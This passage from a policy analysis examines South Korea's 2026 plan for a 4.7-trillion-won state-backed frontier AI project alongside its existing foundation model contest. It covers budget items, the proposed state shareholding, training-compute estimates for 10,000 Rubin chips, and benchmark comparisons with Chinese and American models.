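The other worry is that attackers will have something like Mythos and Korean defenders will not. Addressing that does require a model near the frontier. Yet Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and hoped for a model close to China's best. That may be a reasonable target for 5 trillion won of state money and matching private investment. But such a model would not match the one that prompted the review, and Ryu did not explain how much it would help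 in cyber defence.

Some of the defensive work does not need a new frontier model. Project Canopy, a group led by the Korean security firm Theori, found hundreds of serious flaws in trial runs on targets such as the government's standard software framework and school systems. Its chairman, Park Se-joon, argued for using several models together with outside partners, because relying on any one of them had obvious limits. Canopy also helps developers write fixes, which small firms and public bodies often lack the staff to do.

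The ministry's own budget is a further reason for doubt. It had asked for money to run a centre for managing vulnerabilities, but the government left this out of the proposal, and Bae told lawmakers that checks on the flaws in basic infrastructure had lost out to other priorities. 안 and 서 (2026) reported the exchange in *독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"*. A government that was mainly worried about Mythos-style attacks would surely have found the money for that first. (The same budget does include separate funds for security-focused models and for detecting AI-assisted hacking.)

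A better security argument for separation, which neither official seems to have made, concerns the release of models. The foundation model project rewards teams for publishing their models, while Anthropic withheld Mythos because it thought general release would be dangerous. If a Korean developer built a model with similar abilities, the state would not want anyone to be able to download it. A project that might produce such a model needs its own release rules, and the state would need some say over who can use the model. Bae's description of frontier AI as a "national strategic asset" points in this direction.

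Bae's argument about industry supports having two programmes most directly. A frontier model may be too slow and too expensive for a factory that inspects thousands of parts an hour. In the first project, the same teams had to maximise general ability and minimise the cost of each answer, though these goals lead to different choices about model size and data.

Lee Seong-yeob doubted that the division would last. Once a Korean frontier model existed, he said, companies and public institutions would probably use it instead of the foundation models. This seems right for general office work, where people tend to want the best assistant available, but less convincing for factories. Even there, the two tracks depend on each other, since developers often use a large model to train smaller ones. Choi warned against paying twice for the same datasets. The industrial argument therefore supports separate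 goals and tests, with a good deal of sharing between the tracks.

The ministry has not yet separated the two tracks' goals, which are set against roughly the same standard. On 6 October Bae told lawmakers that the third round of the old project aimed for models close to the open-weight models used around the world. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. The day before, the Electronic Times reported that the frontier project aimed to surpass the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

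Bae then broadened the frontier project's purpose further. In another social media post that morning, he presented it as a way to build the ability to look ahead to superintelligence and lead progress towards it, the Electronic Times reported. At the audit, he added the aim of solving problems that humanity had not been able to solve before. These reasons are hard to test, and they are an odd fit for a plan to catch up with China's open models.

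By Bae's account, the ministry sought far more money because of the need for scale, and decided to hold a separate competition because it feared favouritism. Industry's different needs are a good reason to keep two programmes, but they were just as real in June 2025, when the ministry put both aims into one programme.

### Han's objection and the "moving target"

On 30 September Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, attacked the claim that the AI landscape had changed. "U.S. and Chinese AI were already continuing to advance back then," he wrote on Facebook, in Nam's translation. "What was lacking was our strategy."

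Reporters raised a similar point with Ryu two days later. He answered that the ministry had described the project from the beginning as a game against a moving target, and had always expected to adjust its goals and evaluation methods at each stage. Pressed on whether companies could still trust government policy, he said that AI had changed faster than anyone expected. He added that a government that changes its policy has to show that circumstances justified the change, and that the ministry was not trying to avoid responsibility.

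The reply is correct but incomplete. The six-month window in the 95 percent target shows that the ministry knew the standard would rise. But this also supports Han's case, because the ministry tied that moving target to a fixed prize of 1,000 GPUs for each finalist in 2027, set in the summer of 2025. Anyone who expected the leaders to keep improving should also have expected that following them would take more resources. And if the project was always meant to be adjustable, the ministry has to explain why it could not adjust it.

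Han's version is too simple in other respects. In mid-2025 nobody could have known that an American company would withhold its best model from the public, or that Washington would restrict the model's export a few months later. The chip shortage was also real. Concentrating Korea's chips on one developer would have meant choosing that developer before any had trained a model for the project, and the choice would almost certainly not have been Motif.

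The stronger criticism is that the ministry carried on with the existing programme after it knew Korea needed a separate frontier project. By July Bae was telling reporters that such a project was needed and would cost trillions of won. In August the ministry still went ahead with the evaluation that removed Motif, and in September it let the other three teams begin another round before it could tell them how the two projects would fit together.

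## The frontier track as announced in October 2026

Ryu presented the two-track plan on Friday 2 October at the Seoul office of the National Information Society Agency, and newspapers published their reports at noon the following Monday. By then the ministry had issued a clarification, because reporters could not tell whether Ryu had described one programme or two.

### One programme or two

At the briefing, Ryu said the ministry was switching the project to two tracks because the goal for model development had risen to frontier level. When a reporter asked whether the foundation model project had in effect failed or ended, he said "evolution" or "diffusion" described the change better than "absorption". Officials said most of the details were still under discussion, and ZDNet Korea reported that journalists kept asking similar questions.

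In a written statement that night, the ministry said the frontier project was separate and new, and would neither stop nor replace the old one. It said the confusion arose when officials tried to explain that the two projects would not be completely cut off from each other.

The difference matters most to the two teams that will win the old contest. According to 안, Ryu had said that the ministry would certainly choose two finalists but was still considering whether to support them in 2027 as originally planned or in some other way. The statement promised that the planned fourth round of support would go ahead. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were training models to win that support, so the promise was probably the day's most important news for them.

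It also affects who has a claim to the frontier money. Because the ministry made the frontier project a new one, it is open to anyone, whereas the two winners of the contest would naturally expect to run it if it were the next stage. Ryu said the ministry was considering some incentive or priority for the finalists in the selection, but that this must not distort how the state allocates its resources, and that the ministry also had to be fair to any outside company with better technology.

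Press reports used "two tracks" to mean different things. Jie describes them as a frontier project and a separate effort to deploy Korean models. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, describes them as the frontier project and the last year of the old contest. 정 (2026), in *독파모 계속 간다···정부, 4.7조 프론티어AI와 '투트랙'*, describes the old project itself as spreading into industry and research. The statement confirmed that the foundation model project would continue, but it is still unclear how much its finalists should keep building general models in 2027. Their 95 percent target formally stands, and ZDNet Korea noted that the target's overlap with the frontier goal was one reason people in the industry suspected the old project was ending.

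### The target

Ryu had ruled out parity with the richest American companies. He thought that with about 5 trillion won from the state and corresponding private investment, Korea could aim for a model comparable to China's top open models. The Korean verb he used, 버금가다, means to rank just after something, so a model slightly behind the Chinese leaders would still meet the goal. The Electronic Times reported a stronger aim, to surpass the Chinese models, and Nam's description of a model "capable of competing" with them is also a little stronger than Ryu's.

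The ministry's statement also listed national security and major challenges facing humanity as purposes of the project. Bae's remarks to lawmakers suggest that these challenges are hard, unsolved problems, presumably mostly scientific ones.

Of these aims, only the comparison with Chinese models provides a benchmark, and it is not yet specific enough to test. The ministry would have to specify which models and tests it will use, and the date of the comparison. A Korean model that matches the best Chinese model of December 2026 might be well behind newer ones by the time it is ready. If the developer instead has to match the best model available on delivery day, the standard will keep changing during development, as it did for the teams in the old project.

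The ministry could also test security, for example by giving the model a fixed set of government software and comparing the number of serious flaws it finds with the number existing models find. Scientific problems are harder to plan around, because nobody knows in advance which ones a model of a given strength will solve. The ministry had not proposed a test for security or scientific problems.

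Ryu acknowledged part of the problem. He said the ministry was discussing specific goals with experts to replace what he called the vague standard of 95 percent of a frontier model. It was also asking them how to define a result that taxpayers would consider worth the money. But the government had put a price on the project before it had an answer. Joo (2026) reported the figure of 4.7 trillion won in early September.

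The number of chips seems to come from a more ambitious goal. Bae said in June that Korea would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to build a model at the level of Claude Mythos, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026). *Government* (Kim and Han, 2026) reported that the ministry was still calling for a focus on "Mythos"-level AI in July. By October the ministry had lowered its target to the level of the best Chinese open models, but the order was still for 10,000 chips. Ryu did not explain the change. The ministry may have decided its June estimate was too optimistic, or it may have wanted a more achievable goal.

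### What the 4.7 trillion won would buy

The 1 September budget proposal, as 서 reported it, lists three items for the frontier effort.

| Item | Amount (billion won) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class | 3,850 | 82.4% |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 | 17.1% |
| Training of AI researchers | 25 | 0.5% |
| Total | 4,675 | 100% |

The coverage gives two figures for the project because its total, 4.675 trillion won, becomes 4.7 trillion when rounded to one decimal place and 4.6 trillion when the later digits are dropped. Ryu used the higher figure on 2 October. Four days later, lawmakers and Bae used the lower one, according to 서's report of the parliamentary audit. The budget passed on 2 December also has 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

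It is less clear whether the 25 billion won for talent is part of the equity investment. Nam's breakdown of the equity money includes only chips and data, which total 4.65 trillion won and could also be reported as either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion. Buying shares in return for training researchers would be odd, so the talent money may well be an ordinary grant that the ministry counts under the same goal.

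The larger figure of 5.59 trillion won that also appears in reports about the project is the ministry's whole budget for top-level AI models and technology. The three items above make up 84 percent of it. The remaining 0.92 trillion or so presumably pays for the other work that 서 lists beside them, such as smaller and more efficient models, AI that runs on a user's device, autonomous agents and defences against AI-assisted hacking. The 5.59 trillion is part of a total AI budget of 9.42 trillion won, about half of which would go to the frontier effort.

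The government planned to buy the chips in 140 racks, according to a project document that lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon's office obtained and Money Today described. Each rack holds 72 Rubin chips and 36 ordinary processors, for a total of 10,080 Rubin chips. These are in addition to the 52,000 advanced GPUs that the ministry already aimed to secure by 2028.

The government budgeted 27.5 billion won per rack, more than twice what analysts expected the hardware to cost. Bernstein had estimated about 12.3 billion won and Morgan Stanley about 10.5 billion. The government said it had allowed for infrastructure and for further price rises during the chip shortage. At Bernstein's price, the 140 racks would cost about 1.7 trillion won, leaving more than 2 trillion for those two items. The document apparently did not show how much was for each, so it is hard to tell whether the extra money is a prudent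 reserve or the purchase is expensive.

The data budget works out at roughly 0.8 won per token. That is far too expensive for ordinary web text, which developers can collect in bulk. SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens, eight times as many as this budget would provide, so the new data must supplement cheaper material. It would probably consist of things like licensed books, technical records and problems written by specialists. 서 describes the item as building data and Nam as buying it. The ministry had set aside only about 44 billion won for data when the foundation model project's five teams started.

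The published breakdown doesn't include engineers' salaries or the electricity to run the chips. The price of the racks may include some of the power equipment, but the developer would presumably have to pay its staff and electricity bills out of the private money it brings.

### From the open call to a state shareholding

The state would pay for all this by buying a share of whatever company or alliance does the work. The accounts by 안, 이 and Nam suggest roughly this sequence:

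1. The ministry opens a public call for applicants as soon as the National Assembly approves the 2027 budget in December.
2. It evaluates the applicants and selects one or more, as early as February 2027. The results of the old project's third-stage evaluation, which the ministry expects in the middle of that month, will be taken into account.
3. The Korea Development Bank carries out its financial review. It would presumably examine the business plan and the price of the shares.
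4. The state pays in its money and receives shares.
5. The participants bring in private money to match it.
6. If the company makes profits or becomes more valuable, the state can collect dividends or sell its shares. Nam reported that the government chose equity so that the public could eventually share in the returns.

The order of the last few steps is partly a guess, because officials did not say whether the private money had to be in place before the state paid. The timetable also looks tight, since Ryu said the financial review would take considerable time but hoped to choose the recipient in February and start development soon afterwards.

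The money would come from the Future Response Fund, which the government was creating to save the extra tax revenue from the chip boom and invest it over the long term. The Korea Development Institute's economic policy magazine explained in August 2026 that a fund can support the same field for longer than an ordinary budget, which has to be spent within the year. The fund would have five accounts. The one for economic growth could make loans and buy shares as well as give grants, according to 이. In early October the fund still had no legal basis, because the government had only published the draft law for comment.

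Under a grant, the state pays a company to do a piece of work and can attach conditions, such as publishing the model. The company keeps any profits. The foundation model project worked roughly this way, except that most of the help came as rented chips and data instead of cash. With equity, the state shares in both the profits and the losses. Unlike with a loan, the company does not have to repay the money, but its existing owners end up with a smaller share of the business.

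The size of the state's stake would depend on how much private investors put in and on the value of what the company already owns. Ryu spoke only of a "corresponding" private investment, which suggests a similar amount. But at the audit on 23 October, Park Jeong-ha described the project as 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서. The following table assumes ordinary shares, all bought at the same price. The 5 trillion won business in the last row is hypothetical.

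| State money (trillion won) | Private money (trillion won) | Value of existing business (trillion won) | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 31% |
| 4.7 | 4.7 | 5 | 33% |

The state could be outvoted if it held a third of the shares rather than half, unless a shareholder agreement gave it special rights. The matching ratio therefore determines both how much money the project gets and how much say the government has, and raising more private money would reduce the government's say.

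The returns to the public are uncertain. More than four-fifths of the budget is for chips, which lose much of their value within a few years as newer ones appear. After that, the state's shares will have value only if the company has a model or service that customers pay for.

The terms also determine who loses money first. The National Growth Fund, a separate state investment fund, offers one precedent. The government's 1 trillion won in that fund for 2026 absorbs losses before other investors do, according to *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) from the FSC, the financial regulator. The FSC later said in *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) that public money would also absorb losses first in high-risk and long-term projects. The purpose is to attract private investors who would otherwise stay away.

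If the frontier company raised 4.7 trillion won each from the state and private investors but ended up worth only 5 trillion, each side would have 2.5 trillion left if they ranked equally. If the state took the first losses, private investors would get back all of their 4.7 trillion and the state would keep 0.3 trillion. That arrangement would make it much easier to raise the matching money, but it would also undermine the argument that equity is a better deal for the public than a grant. The ministry had not said which arrangement it wanted.

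### What the ministry had not decided

A special purpose company got the most attention of the options. Ryu said people had naturally assumed there would be one because the state was buying shares, but that the ministry had not decided. On 23 October Bae told lawmakers that the ministry was still discussing whether to use one or invest another way.

If the state bought ordinary shares in SK Telecom, it would own part of a mobile phone business as well as part of an AI project. A separate company would hold only the project, and several firms could own it together. But it would start with no staff or models. Its parent companies would have to lend it both, and each might prefer to keep its best researchers for itself.

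Hyundai Motor Group has set up a company of this kind to buy about 20,000 GPUs. The authorities approved its financing on 26 November, according to 도 (2026) in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*. Hyundai affiliates put in 224.8 billion won of equity and a state-run fund 216 billion, which gives the group a 51 percent stake. The state fund and private lenders provide the other 1.76 trillion won, four-fifths of the total, as low-interest loans. A planned data centre in Haenam, in the south-west, has a similar structure, with 400 billion won of capital and up to 2 trillion won of loans to follow, according to The Asia Business Daily.

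These examples show that Korean authorities know how to set up such a company, but the frontier project is riskier. Hyundai's company will rent its chips to Hyundai, Kia and other firms in the group, so it has customers from the start. A frontier developer would use its chips to build a product that might not sell. Lenders would probably be more cautious, which may be why the ministry wanted equity.

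Several other parts of the design were also open:

- The ministry had not decided what sort of firm should be the anchor company, meaning the one that leads the project, or how other companies could join it.
- Ryu promised start-ups a fair chance, but the matching rule works against them. A firm as small as Motif could hardly raise trillions of won by itself and would need a large partner, which might then want to be in charge.
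- The ministry had not seriously considered whether to allow foreign investment. Foreign money would make the matching target easier to reach, but the old project required that nobody abroad be able to restrict a team's model, and a foreign shareholder with a veto might be able to do that.
- Ryu did not say who would own the finished model.

The company would own the model even if the state held shares in the company. With a third of the shares, the state could not by itself stop the company from publishing the weights or licensing them abroad, or require it to give hospitals access. If the government regards the model as a security and strategic asset for the nation, as Ryu put it, it needs to write the right to do these things into the investment contract or the conditions of the call.

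It was unclear when applicants would learn the rules. Nam reported that the ministry would publish an outline of the criteria later in October. But Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said at the same briefing that the ministry could not announce the details until the budget was final.

### Why a company would join

Ryu did not name any company that had offered to take part. The closest he came was saying that the companies in the foundation model project had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take something like the new project. This was not a promise to invest, since a company can believe that the state should spend trillions of won on AI without wanting to put up the matching trillions itself.

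On 14 October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that it was still unclear what companies could gain from joining. The government had announced a goal and a funding amount, but had not yet settled the selection criteria or the form of support.

The main benefit for the winner would be about ten times as many chips as any team got in the old project, and of a newer type. In return, it would have to raise a lot of money, take on the state as a major shareholder and perhaps accept limits on how it sells the model. A large group such as LG could instead buy fewer chips with its own money and keep full control. A start-up has more to gain from the chips, but might end up with only a minority stake in what it builds.

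The target also makes the business case harder. Chinese companies let anyone download their best open models, so a Korean model of about the same quality would compete with models that are free to license. It could still win customers who cannot use Chinese models for security reasons, or who need better Korean-language performance and local support. The government could be the first large customer, but unless it commits to buying, private investors would have to guess how big that market is.

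The timing is another difficulty, especially for the three remaining teams. An AI industry insider who had served as an expert judge in the old project told 이 that opening a new project before the old one had finished was bound to confuse the participants. The third round runs until the end of January, so LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would have to prepare bids and look for investors while still training their models. They would also have to choose partners before knowing whether they would be finalists, and outsiders would have to bid without knowing how much of an advantage the finalists would get.

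The ministry could have avoided much of this by waiting until the end of February to open the call, a delay of about two months. It could also keep the December date and, on the first day of the call, publish the weight of the third-stage result, the matching ratio and the state's rights over the model. Most companies would then know enough to decide whether to apply.

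## Whether the money and chips match the frontier target

### The gap to the leaders

Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the ministry, compared the best models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index at a breakfast meeting in Seoul on 18 November 2026. The best Korean model had 47 points, the best Chinese model 60 and the best American model 63, according to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*.

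The 47 matches Motif 3's score in August, so Korea's best result belonged to a company the ministry had eliminated three months earlier. The best score Edaily reported for a team still in the contest was 42, for Upstage's Solar Pro 4. If "comparable" to China's best model means within 5 percent of its score, a Korean model needs 57 points, which is 10 more than Motif 3 scored and 15 more than Solar Pro 4.

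Eom's figures seem to come from a version of the index that Artificial Analysis replaced on 4 September. The day before, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which is consistent with the American high of 63 in Eom's figures. The new version doubled the weight of private test questions to 40 percent, and Astra rose to second place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. George Cameron, a co-founder of the firm, said it was natural for scores and ranks to shift as the tests changed, according to 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*.

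By 26 October the top Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 55 points. It ranked fourth overall, three points behind the American leader (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). The scores were lower than Eom's, but the gap between China and the United States was the same.

The index has since changed again. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 in August, but Artificial Analysis' current *A.X-K2* page lists it at 9, against a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. Korea's 13-point gap to China therefore applies only to the old scale.

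The current version averages nine tests in four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the most weight to long practical tasks. In one test, the model uses thousands of files to work through a business project that would take people several weeks. SK Telecom had said it did little training for agent tasks, which probably explains some of the fall.

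The tests are also mainly in English, so a model that is unusually good at Korean gets little credit for it. But there is little sign that Korean models do better than foreign ones even in Korean. Researchers at Seoul National University gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean, and a foreign model came first in all seven areas, by 3.7 to 23.6 percentage points (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). The Korean models included LG's EXAONE 4.0 and SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, which are older than those in the August evaluation, so the gap may have narrowed since.

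On this index, the Chinese target is only three points below the American level that Ryu called unrealistic. The Chinese target is still easier to reach in one respect, because Chinese developers publish their models and many of their methods. A Korean model that matched China's best could also be useful for cyber defence, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second in Artificial Analysis's separate cybersecurity ranking, according to 박.

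### What 10,000 chips can do in 90 days

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak the developer achieves, and the training time in seconds.

Nvidia lists training performance of 1,260 petaFLOPS (1,260 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for a Vera Rubin rack using 8-bit numbers, which make calculations faster but less precise. The rack has 72 Rubin chips, so each chip can do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

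Developers get much less than this, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. SK Telecom's A.X K2 uses 33 billion parameters per token and was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the planned 860,000 GPU-hours, that is roughly 12 percent of the 8-bit peak of a B200, the chip SK Telecom used. A range of 10 to 30 percent of peak therefore seems fair for a Korean developer on new hardware.

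Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. At 20 percent of peak speed, the calculation is:

10,000 × (17.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.2 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The table shows the result for the whole range and for 1,000 B200s, roughly what one team gets in the old contest. Nvidia rates a B200 at 4.5 petaFLOPS for 8-bit calculations.

| Share of peak speed | 10,000 Rubin chips, 90 days | 1,000 B200 chips, 90 days |
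|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 20% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

The new cluster would do about 39 times as much work as the old one, because it would have ten times as many chips and each would be about four times as fast. The multiple would fall to about 18 if the developer trained with more precise 16-bit numbers, because Nvidia lists only 4 petaFLOPS per Rubin chip at that precision.

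### How that compares with other developers

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also has an estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, and a more precise one for Doubao-pro, an older model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is closer to what Korea wants to match. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the six-operations rule gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ training operations, and twice as many tokens would double that.

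The last two columns of the next table show how long each run would take at 20 percent of peak speed.

| Model | Training compute | Basis | 10,000 Rubin chips | 1,000 B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (US) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | 165 days | 18 years |
| Claude Opus 4 (US) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative | 50 days | 5 years |
| Doubao-pro (China) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 8 days | 11 months |
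| Kimi K3 (China) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 30 trillion tokens assumed | 6 days | 8 months |
| A.X K2 (Korea) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | SK Telecom's figures | 13 hours | 3 weeks |

Ryu's claim that 1,000 chips per team are too few is well supported. One training run on the scale of Kimi K3 would occupy all of a team's chips for eight months, longer than a round of the contest. With 10,000 Rubin chips, the same run would take about a week, even if the assumed token count is somewhat too low.

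A Korean run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations would compare less well with American models. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 both date from 2025, and later American models have probably used more computation. Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, so the Korean model would join a fairly large group.

The cluster is also small by world standards. Epoch AI counted about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. Korea's 10,000 Rubin chips would have about 1 percent of those chips' combined 8-bit computing speed.

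### What the budget pays per chip and per token

Dividing 3.85 trillion won by 10,000 chips gives 385 million won per chip. That figure includes the allowance for infrastructure and rising prices, and may also cover the network between racks, storage, cooling, spare parts and tax.

Analysts put the hardware at less than half the budgeted price, but buying looks better when compared with renting. A ministry official's estimate for the old contest implies a rent of about 80 million won a year per GPU. One Rubin chip is budgeted at nearly five times that, but it does the work of almost four B200s in 8-bit training. The state would therefore pay about 99 million won for each B200's worth of speed, or 15 months' rent. If the developer keeps the chips busy for three or four years, buying them is reasonable even at the budgeted price, although the rent includes things a buyer may have to pay for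 separately, such as power and a building.

Buying the chips also means that the final training run uses only a small part of what the state pays for. Over a four-year working life, a 90-day run accounts for about 6 percent of the chips' cost, or some 240 billion won.

The data budget of 0.8 won per token is harder to judge because it could cover very different kinds of data. At that rate, a publisher would earn 80,000 won for a book of 100,000 tokens, which is a plausible licence fee, but a specialist who wrote a problem with a 2,000-token solution would earn an implausibly low 1,600 won. Most of the trillion tokens will therefore have to be existing material or text generated by other models. Eom seems to have generated text in mind, as 안 reported that he spoke of securing basic "seed data" and then amplifying it. In that case the price per token is a poor guide to whether the budget is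 sufficient, because a developer can produce a great deal of synthetic text from a small amount of expensive expert work.

A trillion tokens would make up only about 3 percent of a 30-trillion-token training set. The developer would have to find the rest itself.

### What the calculation leaves out

Developing a model on 10,000 chips takes longer than the 90-day final training run, because the developer first has to test designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of what several AI companies spent on computing for research and development. If experiments took three times as much computing as the final run, the whole project would occupy the cluster for about a year.

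In reinforcement learning, which follows the main training run, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3 in 51 million sandboxes (small isolated virtual computers), according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The six-operations rule does not count this work, much of which needs ordinary processors as well as GPUs. This stage also matters most for the long practical tasks on which Korean models do badly.

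Serving users also takes chips. For a separate public chatbot service, a ministry official estimated that about 2,000 B200s could handle 10 million users a day, 서 reported. Only about 500 Rubins would provide the same 8-bit speed. But a model like Kimi K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as A.X K2, and agents work for much longer than chatbots do. Even on its low-effort setting, Kimi K3 averages 18 minutes per task on the index. A popular frontier model could easily occupy much of the cluster that its successor needs for training.

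Electricity would cost about 44 billion won a year before cooling, or roughly 1 percent of the price of the chips, assuming each of the 140 racks draws 200 kilowatts and power costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour. Finding a site with 28 megawatts to spare by the time the chips arrive may be harder than paying for the power.

The chips' arrival date is also uncertain. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, point out that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but cannot guarantee access to the newest chips by spending more. The state would compete for them with Korean companies, and SK Group alone has committed to 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

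The budget has only 25 billion won for people, against 3,850 billion for chips, though Eom himself said a small number of top researchers drive the field. Korea may also lose some of its top researchers. Kan and colleagues think Motif might have to leave the country to find money and chips now that it is out of the contest. The frontier project could prevent that, but only if Motif finds a partner large enough to bid.

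### Efficient rivals and the case for optimism

Motif is also the best reason to think that Korea can meet the frontier target. Kan and colleagues called Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China, ahead of those from Nvidia and Thinking Machines, an American startup that had raised $2 billion. They estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at September's prices. The frontier budget is more than 200 times that amount.

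Chinese developers have gone further with limited hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Yet Chinese models are a few points behind American ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that a new architecture and better training methods made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability. Tom's Hardware reported that Bank of America analysts took Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese developers can make large gains despite their shortage of chips.

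A Korean developer can borrow much of this, as Upstage did with one of Moonshot's earlier methods. Moonshot has published the code for its attention mechanism, its sandboxes and its way of spreading the model's experts across chips. Developers who follow the leaders can avoid many failed experiments, but only while the leaders keep publishing.

Private money would help too. At the budgeted price, the 11 trillion won that one lawmaker mentioned would buy nearly 29,000 more chips. Computing capacity is also due to grow. Kan and colleagues describe a $919 billion plan, led by SK Group, GS Group and Naver, for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. The frontier cluster would need about a third of 1 percent of the capacity due by 2029. Kan and colleagues expect the companies to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI, but Korea could choose to use more of it.

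### A fixed cluster against moving rivals

The examples of Motif and China suggest that skill has mattered more than scale, which is less encouraging for a plan that puts 82 percent of its money into chips. Ten thousand chips will not help much if the winning bidder uses them only to build a larger model. On 17 August, Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, beating every Korean model with 27 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Motif 3. LG's model was the largest of the four Korean models and had the lowest score.

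Rivals will also keep releasing new models before the Korean one is finished. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and had replaced it with K3.1 Pro by late October. The ministry hopes to choose a developer in February 2027. The Korea Development Bank then has to examine the deal, and the chips have to arrive. If the developer can start the main training run in autumn 2027, it is unlikely to finish a model before early 2028, about 18 months after Kimi K3's release.

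Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Moonshot or another Chinese developer kept up that pace, starting from the estimate for Kimi K3, its flagship model in January 2028 would take about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The Korean cluster could do 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. Epoch AI's range for annual growth is four to six times, which would put the training compute between 1.5 and 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The top of that range is slightly more than the cluster could do in 90 days.

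So 10,000 chips look roughly right for one model at one date. That leaves little room for delays, though a slowdown in China, where chips are scarce, would create some. Matching the Chinese models of late 2026 would be much easier, since the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If that is what the ministry means by its target, the money is probably enough.

The planned chips would fall short a year later. On the same assumptions, the Chinese flagship of January 2029 would take about 10²⁷ operations to train, and Korea would need some 38,000 Rubin chips to keep up. At the budgeted price, the extra 28,000 would cost about 11 trillion won, as much as all the private money mentioned so far. Newer chips should do the work for less, but someone would still have to pay for them. The 4.7 trillion won comes from a single year's budget, and two weeks before the vote on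 it, Eom said the government was still discussing what exactly to support and how.

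## The industrial track and what the two finalists will receive

If the frontier model is ready in early 2028, Korean companies and public offices will have to use other models until then. The industrial track is supposed to make the models from the existing contest good and cheap enough that these organisations choose them over the Chinese open-weight models many now use.

### What the track should deliver

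The ministry has explained this track in much less detail than the frontier project. The Electronic Times reported on 5 October that several ministries were discussing projects to bring AI into particular fields in 2027, using specialised versions of the contest's models. In November Eom named law, science, manufacturing and security among those fields. According to 안, he said the ministry had so far focused on getting good models and would now focus on getting people and companies to use them.

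A developer can specialise a general model by training it further on documents and worked examples from the field. The developer can also connect the model to a database, so that it looks up the current wording of a law instead of relying on its training, or use a large model's answers to train a small one for a single job. A model that only sorts a shipyard's defect reports needs no case law, so it can be small, fast and cheap. It can also run on the shipyard's own computers, which keeps confidential drawings on site.

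An index of general ability measures little of this. When iNews24 asked experts how the ministry should run the contest's third evaluation, Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, suggested measuring response time, running costs, how well a model works with other software, and results from trials in industry and public services. Lee wanted reproducible figures instead of a vote based on impressions. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University said a sovereign model has to reach a certain level of intelligence and also suit Korean manufacturing, language, culture and security needs. These criteria would also suit the industrial track.

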